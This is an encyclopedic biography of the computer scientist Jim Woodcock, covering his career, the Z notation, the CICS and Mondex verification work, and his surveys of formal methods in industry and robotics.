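# Jim Woodcock: a career in formal methods, from Z at Oxford to robotics at York and Aarhus

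## Posts, honours and editorial work from 1980 to 2026

Jim Woodcock (James Charles Paul Woodcock, born 7 June 1956) is a British computer scientist who works on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques, often with tool support, for specifying, designing and verifying software and hardware. He started in the telephone industry in 1980, spent sixteen years at Oxford, and then moved to Kent and on to York, where he retired in 2024. He still holds posts in Denmark and China. He is most often associated with the Z notation, a specification language that uses set theory and logic to describe a system's state and the operations on it, and with the verification of an electronic purse called Mondex. He later surveyed how industry uses formal methods, and then turned to robots. Almost all of this was joint work, so the question of his own contribution arises with every project.

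Programmers mostly gain confidence in software by running it on some inputs and checking the results, but this doesn't show what happens on inputs nobody tried. Formal methods address this by treating the program, or a model of it, as a mathematical object and reasoning about all its behaviours at once. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, in *Formal Methods* (2009), define the term broadly to include mathematical models at any stage of a program's life. By that definition, an engineer who analyses a mathematical model of the requirements before anyone has written code is using a formal method.

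A specification states precisely what a system must do, without saying how. For a lift, it might require that the doors never open between floors and that the car stops only where someone has called it, without fixing the order of the stops. A more detailed model is a refinement of an abstract one like this if the abstract model allows all of the detailed model's observable behaviours. A controller that always heads for the nearest waiting passenger refines the lift's specification, because the specification permits every journey it makes. A controller that sometimes opens the doors half a metre early does not refine it, because the doors would then open between floors.

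Engineers have two main ways to check such claims by computer. Model checking automatically searches all the states of a model for a violation of a stated property. The lift car can be at one of five floors or in one of the four gaps between them, its doors can be open or shut, and each of five call buttons can be on or off. That makes 9 × 2 × 2⁵ = 576 states, which a computer can search in an instant. With fifty floors there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ states, far too many to check one by one. Theorem proving means building a proof that a computer program checks step by step. One proof can cover a lift with any number of floors, but a person or a program has to find it, and for most of Woodcock's career that was slow, skilled human work.

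### Liverpool, GEC and Oxford

Woodcock took a BSc, an MSc and a PhD in software verification at the University of Liverpool, but the dates are uncertain. The University of York's *Professor Jim Woodcock* dates his BSc in Computation to 1980. Kellogg College's *Prof Jim Woodcock*, the fullest chronology of his career, dates the start of that career to the same year. However, the publisher's description of Foster and Sampaio's *The Application of Formal Methods* (2024), a book of essays in his honour, places the PhD before his career began.

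These dates don't fit together, since he could not have completed two further degrees in the few months between a summer graduation and a job. Either he finished the doctorate while working, or York gave 1980 as the date of the wrong degree. The second explanation looks slightly more likely, because he turned 24 that June, which is late for a first degree on the usual English timetable but about right for a quick doctorate. Neither his old college nor his later employers give a year for the PhD, so its date remains uncertain.

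The job was at the Hirst Research Centre in Wembley, a laboratory of the British electrical company GEC. Woodcock worked there on an experimental distributed telephone exchange and on software for System X, the family of digital exchanges that Britain was then installing. He also worked on a service specification for a private office exchange, which described what the exchange should do for its users. Telephone exchanges were good training for his later work because they run continuously, handle many calls at once, and can have faults that depend on the order in which events arrive.

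The University of Surrey hired Woodcock in 1984 to teach information technology, and a year later he left for Oxford's Programming Research Group under Tony Hoare. Hoare had devised Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation for processes that interact by exchanging messages, and Woodcock has used it ever since. At Oxford he held a junior research fellowship at Wolfson College and then the Atlas Fellowship at Pembroke. He spent much of his time on a project with IBM to model CICS, its transaction processing system. He joined that project as a junior member of the group, supervised by Ib Holm Sørensen, which matters when assigning credit for the work.

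Sources disagree about his rank from this point on. According to the University of York, he was Professor of Software Engineering and Director of the Centre of Excellence at Oxford from 1990 until 2001. According to Kellogg College, he held research fellowships until 1994, when he became a lecturer in computation with a fellowship at the college, and he became a reader in 1997 and a professor only in 2000.

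Kellogg's version is much better supported. It gives a separate year for each promotion, and it comes from the college that took him on in 1994. The publisher's summary in *The Application of Formal Methods* also includes reader among the ranks he has held. In the British system of the time, a reader ranked just below a professor, and York's version leaves no sensible place for that step. The University of York's staff page, *Prof James Woodcock FREng*, lists him as professor and centre director "until 2001", with no starting date. The simplest explanation of the 1990 date is that someone at York applied the title he held at the end of a long stay in Oxford to the whole stay.

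Woodcock founded Oxford's Software Engineering Programme around the time of the 1994 appointment. His main textbook on Z, written with Jim Davies, appeared in 1996. He, Davies and the American computer scientist Jeannette Wing edited the proceedings of the World Congress on Formal Methods, held in Toulouse in September 1999. According to the University of York's *Books*, the first volume opens with papers by Hoare and by Cliff Jones, another founder of the field. Woodcock later took over Jones's journal.

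### Kent, York and the posts abroad

Woodcock left Oxford for the University of Kent in 2001 and joined York in 2004. At York he held the Anniversary Chair in Software Engineering, jointly led the High-Integrity Systems Engineering group, and headed the computer science department from 2012 to 2016. He retired in 2024 and is now an emeritus professor there. He has also been a visiting professor at Trinity College Dublin and the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil.

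Woodcock also did a good deal of work outside these posts. The publisher's summary of his career lists a secure office automation system and a secure version of UNIX, both for the British government. It also lists work on railway signalling with BR Research and the Smith Institute, and on safety-critical control systems for the nuclear inspectorate and British Energy. The University of York's biography for prospective students, *Professor Jim Woodcock*, calls him a long-term government consultant on security verification. Neither account dates this work or separates his share from anyone else's, so they are better evidence of where he worked than of what he achieved there.

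Woodcock's post at Aarhus began in 2019 or shortly afterwards. Aarhus University opened its Centre for Digital Twins on 6 May 2019, with Peter Gorm Larsen, an old collaborator of Woodcock's, as its head. A digital twin is a computer model of a physical machine that runs alongside it and takes in data from it. The best evidence for when Woodcock started is an announcement by the Poul Due Jensen Foundation (2019), which helped to pay for the centre, that he "will join the Centre in a part-time role". His Aarhus research profile includes projects from 2015 onwards, but this does not establish an earlier start, because several of them are York projects that his colleague Ana Cavalcanti managed.

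His title at Aarhus varies with the page:

| Where it appears | Title |
|---|---|
| University of York, biography for students | Professor of Digital Twins |
| Kellogg College, heading | Professor of Mobile and Autonomous Robots |
| Kellogg College, main text | Professor of Software Engineering for Mobile and Autonomous Robots |
| Aarhus University, department page of July 2026 | Professor |

Some of these differences may reflect changes over time rather than errors. York's biography describes him as a serving professor and journal editor, so it predates his retirement. Kellogg's lists 45 years of experience and emeritus status in both roles, so it dates from 2025 or later. His Aarhus title may well have referred first to digital twins and later to robots. The safest title is "Professor", which his employer's page, Aarhus University's *James Woodcock*, gives without naming a field. The staff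 list of the digital twins centre, Aarhus University's *People*, gives only his York chair.

Less information is available about Woodcock's post at Southwest University in Chongqing. Kellogg College calls him Professor of Human-Cyber-Physical Systems and Distinguished Scientist there, and an International Fellow of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In a cyber-physical system, software controls or monitors physical equipment; "human" adds the people who work with it. York's biography for students describes him as a "1,000-talents" professor, a reference to the Chinese government's scheme for recruiting scientists from abroad.

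None of these pages gives a date for the appointment. Woodcock was working with the university's researchers by May 2019, when he gave two talks at a three-day workshop in Chongqing with Zhiming Liu's team. Ye (2019), in *Visit SWU in Chongqing with Prof. Jim Woodcock*, describes the workshop as part of a joint project on cyber-physical systems that change over time. Liu made a five-day return visit that July, with Woodcock as host. Woodcock could have worked on the project without holding a chair at the university, so these visits do not show when the post began.

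### Honours and the Festschrift

Woodcock's first recorded award came in 1992, when he was part of the Oxford team that won the Queen's Award for Technological Achievement for its work with IBM. He became a fellow of the Royal Society of Arts in 2000 and a chartered fellow of the British Computer Society in 2004. The Royal Academy of Engineering elected him a fellow in 2011. He is also a fellow of Formal Methods Europe, the association that runs the field's main conference.

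The Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association has also elected him a fellow, the only one of his honours with a published citation. The citation, reproduced in the University of York's *Jim Woodcock elected a fellow of AAIA*, commends his leadership in software engineering, his commitment to the region, and "using AI techniques in software and systems verification". The last phrase refers to using AI to check other software. His successors at the journal have raised the separate problem of checking AI systems themselves.

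York held a symposium for Woodcock's retirement in September 2024, and the book of essays came out with it. Simon Foster of York and Augusto Sampaio of Pernambuco edited the book, which has fourteen papers. It is a Festschrift, a gift from friends, so its praise is not independent assessment. The list of contributors is more informative. The computer science bibliography dblp includes Cliff Jones, Larsen and He Jifeng in its *Retirement* entry. He Jifeng and Hoare created Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), the framework that gives different programming languages a meaning in one logic.

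The papers range from scheduling tasks on a shared processor to recommending tennis strategies by searching a probabilistic model of a match for good shot choices. Jones wrote one chapter alone and another with Alan Burns. Jonathan Bowen, reviewing the book in early 2025, took Jones's contributions as a sign that active researchers never really retire, and predicted that Woodcock would not either.

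Foster's role as editor fits the publication record. Aarhus University's *Publications* lists about forty items by Woodcock from 2014 onwards. Foster and Cavalcanti each co-wrote fifteen of them. Woodcock is the sole author of only two, one of which is an editorial. Co-authorship does not establish who had which idea, but it does show that the later work was not one man's programme.

### Formal Aspects of Computing

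Jones founded *Formal Aspects of Computing* and published its first issue on 1 March 1989. Woodcock joined him as co-editor-in-chief in 2007, and they both signed *Editorial* (Jones and Woodcock, 2007) that October. Jones handed over in 2008, and Woodcock then ran the journal alone until June 2025. His successors, Maurice ter Beek and Einar Broch Johnsen, say in *Editorial Introducing the New Editors-in-Chief* (2026) that Jones and Woodcock shared the role for a year. It may have been nearer two, because Jones's farewell appeared only in the sixth issue of 2008.

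During Woodcock's time, the journal moved from Springer to the Association for Computing Machinery, and it is now free to read. Ter Beek and Johnsen, who are hardly neutral, call it the primary journal of the formal methods community and credit Jones and Woodcock with making it so. Woodcock marked his departure with a two-page *Farewell Editorial*, which dblp lists in the December 2025 issue.

The new editors, ter Beek and Johnsen, share the job. They took over on 1 July 2025 for a term of three years, much shorter than the nearly two decades that each of the previous two editors served. In their first editorial, of February 2026, they say they want more high-quality submissions on a wider range of subjects, and faster first decisions. They also plan to revise the editorial board to better reflect the field's range of topics, geography and gender balance.

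Artificial intelligence is their main example of a missing topic, and no member of the board they inherited listed it as an area of expertise. They would like papers on formal methods for AI, on the safety and robustness of AI components, and on the formal analysis of systems that learn. This was a large gap by 2026 for a journal about whether software can be trusted. Woodcock himself was interested in the subject, and in 2025 he co-authored a chapter on verifying BDI agents, which are programs that choose their actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

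The editors have also suggested themed issues, technical survey articles, interviews, and columns on teaching, but these are still ideas. They have already dropped the post of dedicated North American editor, which Wing had held. They also now require a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, for every reference that has one, because reviewers need a quick way to check that cited papers exist. The editors point to research on fake citations generated by AI.

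Woodcock may still be editing, since he had a second journal before he gave up the first. York's biography for students names him as editor-in-chief of *Research Directions: Cyber Physical Systems*, published by Cambridge University Press. He has also turned to the history of his subject. *History of Formal Methods*, a call for papers for a special issue of Formal Aspects of Computing, listed Jones and Woodcock as contacts and invited work on key figures and landmark projects.

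His own contribution to that history, *A Brief History of Formal Methods in China*, appeared in the journal in 2026. Woodcock is the second of its four authors, after Naijun Zhan of Peking University and before Ji Wang and Mingshuai Chen, and the only one based outside China. The paper's account begins in the early 1950s, when several Chinese logicians moved from mathematics into theoretical computer science. The field grew quickly in the 1980s, as researchers who had studied or worked in Britain and the United States brought it back to China. In the early 1990s the United Nations University opened an institute for software technology in Macau, which became a centre for research and collaboration. The paper attributes the most recent growth to another wave of young scholars returning from abroad.

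## The Z notation at Oxford: IBM's CICS, a textbook and the Mondex purse

When Woodcock arrived at Oxford in 1985, the Programming Research Group had been developing Z for several years. The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial had brought the early ideas there in 1979, and his colleagues helped to turn them into a usable language. A Z specification consists mostly of schemas, which are named boxes. Each one declares some variables and states what must be true of them. Here is a schema for the state of a simple electronic purse, followed by one for an operation that pays money out of it:

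```
┌─ Purse ──────────────────────
│ balance : ℕ
└──────────────────────────────

┌─ Pay ────────────────────────
│ ΔPurse
│ amount? : ℕ
├──────────────────────────────
│ amount? ≤ balance
│ balance′ = balance − amount?
└──────────────────────────────
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from zero upwards, so a balance can never be negative. ΔPurse brings two copies of the purse's state into the operation, with *balance* as the value before the payment and *balance′* as the value after it. The question mark labels an input. The two lines at the bottom are conditions that must both hold, not instructions to carry out in order.

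If the purse holds 100 and its owner pays 30, the only after-value that satisfies the conditions is 70. No after-value satisfies them if the owner tries to pay 130, so the specifier writes another schema for a refused payment and joins it to Pay with "or". People can build a large specification by joining small schemas in this way.

### CICS and the Queen's Award

Work on CICS, an IBM system that banks, airlines and insurers relied on, shaped much of Z. According to Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, IBM's Hursley laboratory had a contract with Oxford by the end of 1981, and Sørensen and Tim Clement worked on it from the Oxford side. In *Specifying the CICS Application Programmer's Interface*, Hayes (1985) used Z to describe temporary storage, interval control and the message system.

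IBM then used Z while restructuring CICS for a release in June 1990. According to Finney (1998), 268,000 of the release's 768,000 lines of code were new or changed, and 37,000 of those came from Z specifications. The developers attempted very little proof. IBM reported that customers found about 2.5 times fewer problems in the Z code over the first eight months, and that Z had saved 9% of the release's development cost.

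Neither figure is well supported. The published reports do not make clear which other code IBM used for comparison, and IBM did not pick the Z modules at random. Finney also suspects that the 9% leaves out the time spent writing the specifications. An IBM abstract, *Use of software engineering, including the Z notation*, more modestly reports fewer defects for "little additional development cost". Finney and Fenton (1996), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of Z*, considered the case study valuable but the numbers unsubstantiated.

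The 1992 Queen's Award went jointly to IBM and Oxford's Computing Laboratory for developing Z and applying it to CICS. According to the citation, Z reduced costs "significantly". Woodcock worked on the project from 1985 to 1993, and Jones and Thomas say he "sorted out the logic underlying Z", which is the basis for proving things about schemas. Hayes and Steve King wrote the detailed published chapters on CICS. Woodcock's known contribution was therefore more to the notation than to the model of IBM's product.

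Z did not last at Hursley. When Hayes, Hoare, Jones and Sørensen held a reunion in September 2011, they found little trace of it. King and Jones thought this was because Z had too few supporters inside IBM, some of them moved on, and less sympathetic managers took over.

### Using Z

Woodcock wrote *Using Z: Specification, Refinement, and Proof* (1996) with Jim Davies, who had studied mathematics at Oxford and joined the Computing Laboratory as a graduate student in 1986. Davies had already published a book on a timed version of CSP, and he became a lecturer in software engineering at Oxford in 1995. Since 2000, Davies has led the Software Engineering Programme, which Woodcock founded, and he became a professor in 2006.

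The book covers more than specification, as its subtitle indicates. Many users of Z, including most of the CICS developers, stopped at specification. Woodcock and Davies went on to refinement, and they included a set of proof rules that was missing from earlier accounts of Z and had just become necessary for a commercial product.

### What the Mondex purse had to guarantee

Mondex was electronic cash on a smartcard. A team at National Westminster Bank, later called platform seven, started developing it in the early 1990s. One card could pay another directly, without a bank approving the payment. Stepney explains in *Making Smartcards Secure* that the reason was commercial, since clearing an electronic payment through a third party cost at least tens of pence, which was too much for someone buying a pint of milk. But because no bank approved the payments, a criminal who broke the card's security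 could in effect forge money.

The bank therefore aimed for ITSEC Level E6, the highest assurance level in the European security evaluation scheme of the 1990s. E6 required formal models of both the security policy and the design, and a proof linking them. The chip had an 8-bit processor and 256 bytes of working memory, which left little room for elaborate protection. A customer could also cut the power during a payment by pulling out the card.

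The policy had two main properties:

- No value is created: the sum of all the purses' balances never increases.
- All value is accounted for: the sum of all balances and recorded losses never changes.

To express these properties, the formal model gives each purse a *lost* total as well as a balance. A transfer can succeed, do nothing, or lose the money in transit and add it to the paying purse's *lost* total. Suppose purse A holds 100, purse B holds 20, and A pays B 30:

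| | Before | Transfer completed | Transfer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's balance | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| B's balance | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| A's recorded loss | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Sum of balances | 120 | 120 | 90 |
| Balances plus recorded losses | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Both outcomes satisfy the policy, because the balances total 120 or less, and balances plus losses total exactly 120. A faulty card that credited B without debiting A would leave balances of 100 and 50, which breaks both rules. The model also requires that both purses are authentic and that the paying purse has enough money.

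"Secure" here means that if a customer loses money when a payment fails, the loss leaves a record. American Banker's *Mondex-Multos System Wins Top Security Rating* lists, among Mondex's certified claims, an audit trail of incomplete transactions so that customers could get their money back.

### Why the usual proof rules failed

*The certification of the Mondex electronic purse to ITSEC Level E6* (Woodcock, Stepney and colleagues, 2008) gives the fullest account of the work. Susan Stepney and David Cooper, formal methods specialists at the software company Logica, joined the project early in 1994 and chose Z. They soon had a concrete model, because the bank's engineers had already written semi-formal design documents. Finding an abstract model that stated the policy clearly and matched this design was much harder. A small change to the design would have helped, but the engineers were already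 implementing the design and the bank judged the change too expensive.

In the abstract model, a transfer happens in one indivisible step. The concrete model replaces that step with an exchange of messages:

1. B asks A for 30.
2. A deducts 30 from its balance and sends the payment.
3. B adds 30 to its balance and sends an acknowledgement.

Any of these messages can go missing, and an eavesdropper can record one and replay it later. Either card can lose power between steps. If a purse aborts a transfer while waiting for a payment or an acknowledgement, it logs the details. Stepney and Cooper had to prove that the concrete model refines the abstract one even under these conditions.

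The standard method uses a "retrieve relation", which matches each state of the concrete model with the abstract states it could represent. Suppose the concrete model moves from state *c* to state *c′*. Under the forwards rules, the prover starts with an abstract state *a* that matches *c*, and must find an abstract step from *a* to some *a′* that matches *c′*. If the prover can do this for every concrete step, and the starting states also match, then the abstract model can match any sequence of steps the concrete model takes.

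For Mondex it doesn't work, because the two models settle the outcome at different moments. Once A has sent the 30, the money has left A's balance, so the abstract model must already have made its single step, which either completed the transfer or lost the money. In the concrete model the payment is still on its way and may not arrive, so whichever outcome the prover chooses may turn out to be wrong. Every finished run of the protocol does match some run of the abstract model, but the forwards rules require the prover to choose the match before the outcome is decided.

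The backwards rules let the prover choose with hindsight. The prover starts with an abstract state *a′* that matches *c′*, and must find an earlier state *a* that matches *c* and can lead to *a′* in the abstract model. The prover can therefore treat the abstract transfer as completed if B ends up with 50, and as lost if the payment disappeared.

Backwards proofs also have a drawback, since they work only if the more concrete model excludes states that could never arise, such as an acknowledgement for a payment that nobody made. Excluding these states requires conditions that cover all the purses and messages at once. A real purse can access only its own memory, so an accurate model of the design cannot include such conditions.

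Stepney and Cooper solved this by putting a third model between the other two. The "between" model has almost the same purses and messages as the concrete one, with the global conditions added. They used the backwards rules to prove that the between model refines the abstract model, which was most of the work. They then used the forwards rules to prove that the concrete model refines the between model. Together the two proofs show that the concrete model refines the abstract one.

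### Who did what

The Logica team were confident that their result was true but could not prove it with the published rules for Z. Woodcock then explained why. Oxford researchers already knew the general theory of backwards refinement, and knew that Z's rules were incomplete. Some academics had dismissed the backwards rules as unimportant in practice because nobody had come across a major real system that seemed to need them.

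The general theory did not apply directly to Z, and the evaluators could not be expected to take new rules on trust. Cooper, Stepney and Woodcock therefore wrote an 80-page derivation of the rules from first principles. The derivation also exposed hidden assumptions in the existing rules, especially about finalisation, the step that defines what an observer can see of the system at the end. Finalisation matters for Mondex because the published abstract model has no operation for inspecting a purse, so finalisation is what makes the balances and recorded losses visible.

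Stepney and Cooper then applied the rules to Mondex in more than 200 pages of hand-written mathematics. They found a small flaw in one of the minor protocols and showed the bank a scenario in which the flaw would compromise security. The bank changed the design. The proof thus altered the product as well as certifying it, which is the best evidence that it was worth the effort.

Stepney and Cooper built the models and proved the refinement, with Woodcock as their consultant. Logica's evaluation unit could not independently judge a proof by its colleagues, so John Clark and Jeremy Jacob of the University of York evaluated the formal work, and the unit handled the rest of the assessment. The University of York says that Woodcock "helped create the theory and practical verification" for Mondex, which is fair if it mainly credits him with the theory.

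### The date of the certificate

Woodcock and colleagues date the E6 certificate to 1997 in their introduction and to 1999 in their history of the project. The correct date is almost certainly 1999. Stepney, writing while she still worked at Logica, also gives 1999, and says that Multos, a secure operating system for smartcards, received its certificate in the same year. The two accounts are not independent, because the 2008 history reuses some of her earlier writing.

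However, the contemporary news report supports the later date. According to American Banker, the certificate covered Mondex running on Multos and a particular Hitachi chip. The developers decided to take Multos to E6 only once they could see that Mondex would reach it, and Multos then needed several hundred pages of proof of its own. This is hard to fit in before the end of 1997. Clark and Jacob were more likely evaluating the Mondex proof that year, since the paper repeatedly refers to the state of proof tools "around 1997".

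Stepney describes Mondex and Multos as the first products to reach E6. American Banker reported that no other commercial product had got beyond E4. Duncan Brown, an analyst at the research firm Ovum, told the paper that the rating was "nice, but probably not necessary".

### What the proof left out

Two hundred pages of hand proof could easily contain mistakes. Stepney and Cooper used software to check that many of their formulas were well formed, but no program checked the reasoning. When the evaluation began, it was not settled whether E6 allowed this. Clark and Jacob decided that it did, reasoning that the highest level is meant to reduce risk substantially and cannot guarantee perfection. They then reviewed the formal documents line by line.

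The developers defend working by hand on the grounds that the proof tools of the mid-1990s were inadequate. Stepney later tried to repeat the proofs with tools and found that the tools were not good enough. She and her co-authors add that working by hand taught them why the protocols were correct and made it easier to find the cause of the flaw. They also admit that much of the reworking was merely tedious.

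The model also idealises the cryptography. A purse signs certain messages with a hash function, which turns each one into a short code. The proof assumes that different messages always have different codes, which was not true of the function on the card. The justification was that the function was "sufficiently injective", meaning that clashes would be rare enough not to matter, and the evaluators accepted this as a sensible compromise. This reasonably addresses accidental clashes, but determining whether an attacker could forge a message requires an analysis of the actual cryptography.

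The model also lets a purse's sequence numbers grow for ever, while the card stored them in a fixed number of bytes. The authors reply that the card would wear out before the numbers ran out, which seems adequate. The model's unlimited log for each purse matters more, because the real log was small and could fill up in ordinary use. Richard Banach and his colleagues, including Stepney, later used cases like these to develop retrenchment, a looser relation than refinement that specifies exactly where a detailed model departs from the abstract one.

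The largest gap lies between the design and the code. E6 required a proof about the design and let developers build the rest by careful but less formal methods, so nobody proved that the program on the card behaved like the concrete model. Clark and Jacob saw that a developer could exploit this by proving something trivial and leaving the difficult steps informal. They judged the Mondex proof substantial enough to avoid that criticism. The whole product also went through rigorous testing, which the evaluators assessed.

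The 2008 paper reports that no errors were found in any part of Mondex to which the team had applied formal methods. The people who did the work and those who evaluated it wrote the paper together, so its report is not independent.

### Later checks by machine

In 2000 Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock published a version of the specification and proof that left out much of the commercial functionality to keep the size manageable. It became a standard test problem. In January 2006 it was the pilot project for the Grand Challenge in Verified Software, an international programme that Hoare had started, and for its repository of verified software. Eight groups worked on it, each using a different method. Woodcock and Leo Freitas worked on the original Z with the theorem prover Z/Eves.

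The KIV group's *Mondex Verification using KIV* describes one of the closest repetitions. The group used the KIV theorem prover to check the original backwards refinement with the original invariant, the set of conditions that must hold throughout every run. They confirmed the central result by machine and found small errors in the hand proofs and the underlying refinement theory, none of which overturned the result.

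Tahina Ramananandro used Alloy, which searches for counterexamples only among small cases, such as systems with a few purses. Ramananandro found mistakes in the reasoning of the original proofs and proposed repairs. Michael Butler and Divakar Yadav started again in Event-B, a later method by Abrial, and reached the protocol through a series of small refinements. Their work supports the protocol's design, but it does not check the original argument line by line.

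The KIV group also went further than the original team by adding a level that models the cryptography and, below it, a working version of Mondex in JavaCard, a form of Java for smartcards. They then proved that the security properties carry over from the abstract model to this code. Their proof does not cover the program that NatWest's engineers wrote for the 8-bit chip.

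## What formal methods achieved in practice: the surveys of 2009 and 2019

CICS and Mondex were successes, but two projects are too few to show how well formal methods usually work. Woodcock twice helped to assess the wider record. In 2009 he published a survey of industrial projects with Peter Gorm Larsen, Juan Bicarregui of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory and John Fitzgerald of Newcastle University. In 2019 he was the third author of a paper that weighed the strengths and weaknesses of formal methods and argued for applying them to robots.

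### Sixty-two projects

Between November 2007 and December 2008, Woodcock and colleagues used a structured questionnaire to collect data on 62 industrial projects, including Mondex. People who had worked on the projects supplied the data for 56 of them, and the researchers filled in the other six from published accounts. Transport was the largest field, with 16 projects, followed by finance with 12.

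Respondents reported how formal methods had affected their project:

| | Improved | Worsened | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |

The most common reason respondents gave for better quality was that formal methods had helped detect faults. Several said that writing the specification had added time at the start, and some of them thought the project had made up that time later.

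The results for time and cost come from few projects. About 23 reported lower costs and about four reported higher ones. The last column combines projects where formal methods made no difference with projects where the effect was unknown. Only half of the projects reported on cost, so most of the 56% in that column must be missing data.

The survey also found that model checking rose from 13% of projects in the 1990s (about 3 of 23) to 51% in the 2000s (about 19 of 37). A statistical test put the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance at about 3 in 1,000, but the test cannot correct for how the authors found the projects. The authors attribute the rise to theoretical advances and faster hardware, estimating that a typical desktop computer had become perhaps 10,000 times more powerful over two decades. The use of proof and refinement did not change significantly.

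Some of the paper's case studies are better evidence than its percentages, because they include measurements. The chip maker Inmos ran a formal and a conventional development of the T800 processor's floating-point unit in parallel. The formal one finished at least three months earlier, and each month's delay would have cost an estimated $1 million.

Verifying the microcode of a processor for the avionics company Rockwell Collins took more than 300 hours per instruction. To test the method, the company planted two subtle errors in the code it sent to the research institute SRI International, and SRI found both. On a second processor, the time per instruction fell by almost a factor of ten, until the team reached more complex instructions and had to devise new techniques.

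The software company Praxis built the core of Tokeneer, a secure entry system for the US National Security Agency. The whole project took 260 person-days and produced about 10,000 lines of core code. Only two defects were known by 2009. One was an overflow that could occur when the program converted seconds to tenths of a second. Praxis had left out the relevant proof condition in 2003 because its tools could not handle many conditions of that kind, and it found the bug after improving the tools.

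### What the questionnaire could not show

Woodcock and his co-authors sent an open invitation to as many communities as they could, but they admit that this may have favoured the people they knew best, and that people who saw no value in formal methods were probably under-represented. The answers support this suspicion. Respondents agreed in 95% of cases that using formal methods had been successful, and nobody disagreed or ruled out using a similar method again. Yet the paper also describes a failed experiment at Rockwell Collins with a specification language called RAISE.

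The participants also judged their own results. Someone who spent two years on a project may want to think well of it, and usually can't know what it would have cost by other means. One respondent put the extra design effort at about 10%, "by rule-of-thumb", and presumed a large saving on maintenance, based on assumed fault rates for ordinary software. The authors quote this answer and say they were surprised by how few projects had data on time and cost. They do not treat self-assessment as a separate source of bias.

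The survey's list of limits also omits its lack of a comparison group. A team that adopts formal methods may also be more skilled than average or spend longer on requirements, and either could improve quality. The survey cannot separate these causes from the effect of formal methods. Among the case studies, only the T800, a single chip, had a conventional rival for comparison.

Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and the same two colleagues were blunter in a short companion paper, *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*. They say that the review is "not a statistical survey" and is no basis for general inferences. They also note that very few published reports describe a second use of formal methods, although 75% of respondents said they would use similar methods again. The survey is therefore good evidence that formal methods could work in many industries, but provides little evidence of how often they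 do.

### The Verified Software Repository

The authors hoped to get better evidence from the Verified Software Repository, a shared collection of verified programs that Bicarregui, Hoare and Woodcock had described in a 2006 paper. In 2003 Hoare had proposed a "verifying compiler", which would check that a program was correct as well as compiling it. His proposal grew into the Grand Challenge that had used Mondex as its pilot, and then into the Verified Software Initiative, officially launched in 2008.

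The Repository was to hold hundreds of programs, totalling several million lines of code, along with their specifications, designs and tests. Software tools would check every program. Each claim of correctness would come with a plain statement of its assumptions and limits. Woodcock and colleagues wanted each experiment to include a hypothesis and a record of its costs, and to produce theorems that the next team could reuse.

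Mondex and Tokeneer were two of the seven pilot projects. The others were a file store for NASA's flash memory, the small operating-system kernel FreeRTOS, the software for British radio spectrum auctions, a heart pacemaker, and Microsoft's hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine. In the Mondex pilot, checking the Z proofs by machine cost 10% as much as the original development. The survey concluded that the original team had been too cautious in working by hand, but the pilot had tools ten years newer than theirs.

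The Repository gave researchers common problems to work on, but it does not seem to have become the body of evidence its founders wanted. In *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2019), Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock still found strong evidence of effectiveness scarce. They suggested "a specific standardised repository" of case studies as a good start, so the first one had probably not succeeded.

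Woodcock and his co-authors had also planned to review industrial practice again after five, ten and fifteen years. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with the major earlier surveys, which lists the 2009 survey but no sequel to it.

### The case for robots

The 2019 paper analyses published research rather than surveying projects again. Its lead author was Mario Gleirscher, then at York, so it is better evidence of a position Woodcock shared than of his own findings.

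Hoare once asked how software had become so reliable without proof. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie answered that better programming languages, defensive programming, inspection and testing had prevented many dangerous practices. Formal methods have little to add if these measures are enough, but Gleirscher and Foster reply that the measures may not remain enough as software becomes more complex. Their main example is robots and autonomous systems.

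The paper finds that formal methods make requirements more precise and can expose design errors early, and that many practitioners consider them useful. But the methods are hard to learn, and a proof about a model can fail in the real world if the model leaves out something important. Most of the evidence that formal methods work is anecdotal or comes from research laboratories. The paper cites a recommendation for a credible test, which would compare ten projects that use formal methods with ten similar ones that do not.

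The 2019 survey also considers whether proof can scale. The software measurement specialists Capers Jones and Olivier Bonsignour estimated that Windows 7 contained about 32,000 algorithms that would need proving. At four proofs a day, one engineer would need 8,000 working days, or about 36 years. Gleirscher and his co-authors answer that the estimate treats proof as largely manual work, while much research has gone into automating it. They accept that too few people have the training.

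They argue mainly for combining methods. Z describes how a system's state changes and CSP describes how its parts interact, but a robot also has deadlines, continuous motion and uncertain surroundings. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and is set to brake when a person is 0.6 metres away. It needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it appears safe in a model of its motion alone. But if the sensor's message takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the robot travels another 0.2 metres before braking and hits the person. Finding this problem requires a model that covers both the message and the motion.

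A combined model needs a common meaning for all its parts. The paper presents UTP as a way to provide this meaning, with Circus, a language that combines Z and CSP, as an example of the result. It also says there was still no agreed framework for robots.

The authors see robots as an opportunity for this work partly because of how regulators approve dangerous machines. A developer often has to present an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe in its setting, with evidence for each step. Assurance cases are laborious to write and update. Formal tools could produce some of the evidence and repeat the checks whenever the design changes.

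Gleirscher and colleagues studied 377 reports from public incident databases and found that they rarely documented root causes, such as software faults, in a useful way. Better records would help engineers prevent accidents and help researchers estimate how many accidents formal methods could have prevented.

The 2019 survey makes a good case that robots need combined methods, but not that combined methods will work. The authors present their claims as hypotheses, the boldest being that there is "no stable path to assured autonomy" without integrated formal methods. In the next hypothesis, they concede that the necessary integration "is not currently possible". They were also arguing for their own line of research, since Woodcock had helped to create Circus, a combined method.

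### Later evidence

A survey of 216 professionals, published in 2020, broadly supports the 2019 paper. Respondents intended to use formal methods more in industry, and seemed to find them useful but hard to use. Gleirscher worked on both the survey and the paper, so the survey is not an independent check. The respondents were volunteers, and probably only 1–2% of those who could have seen the invitation replied.

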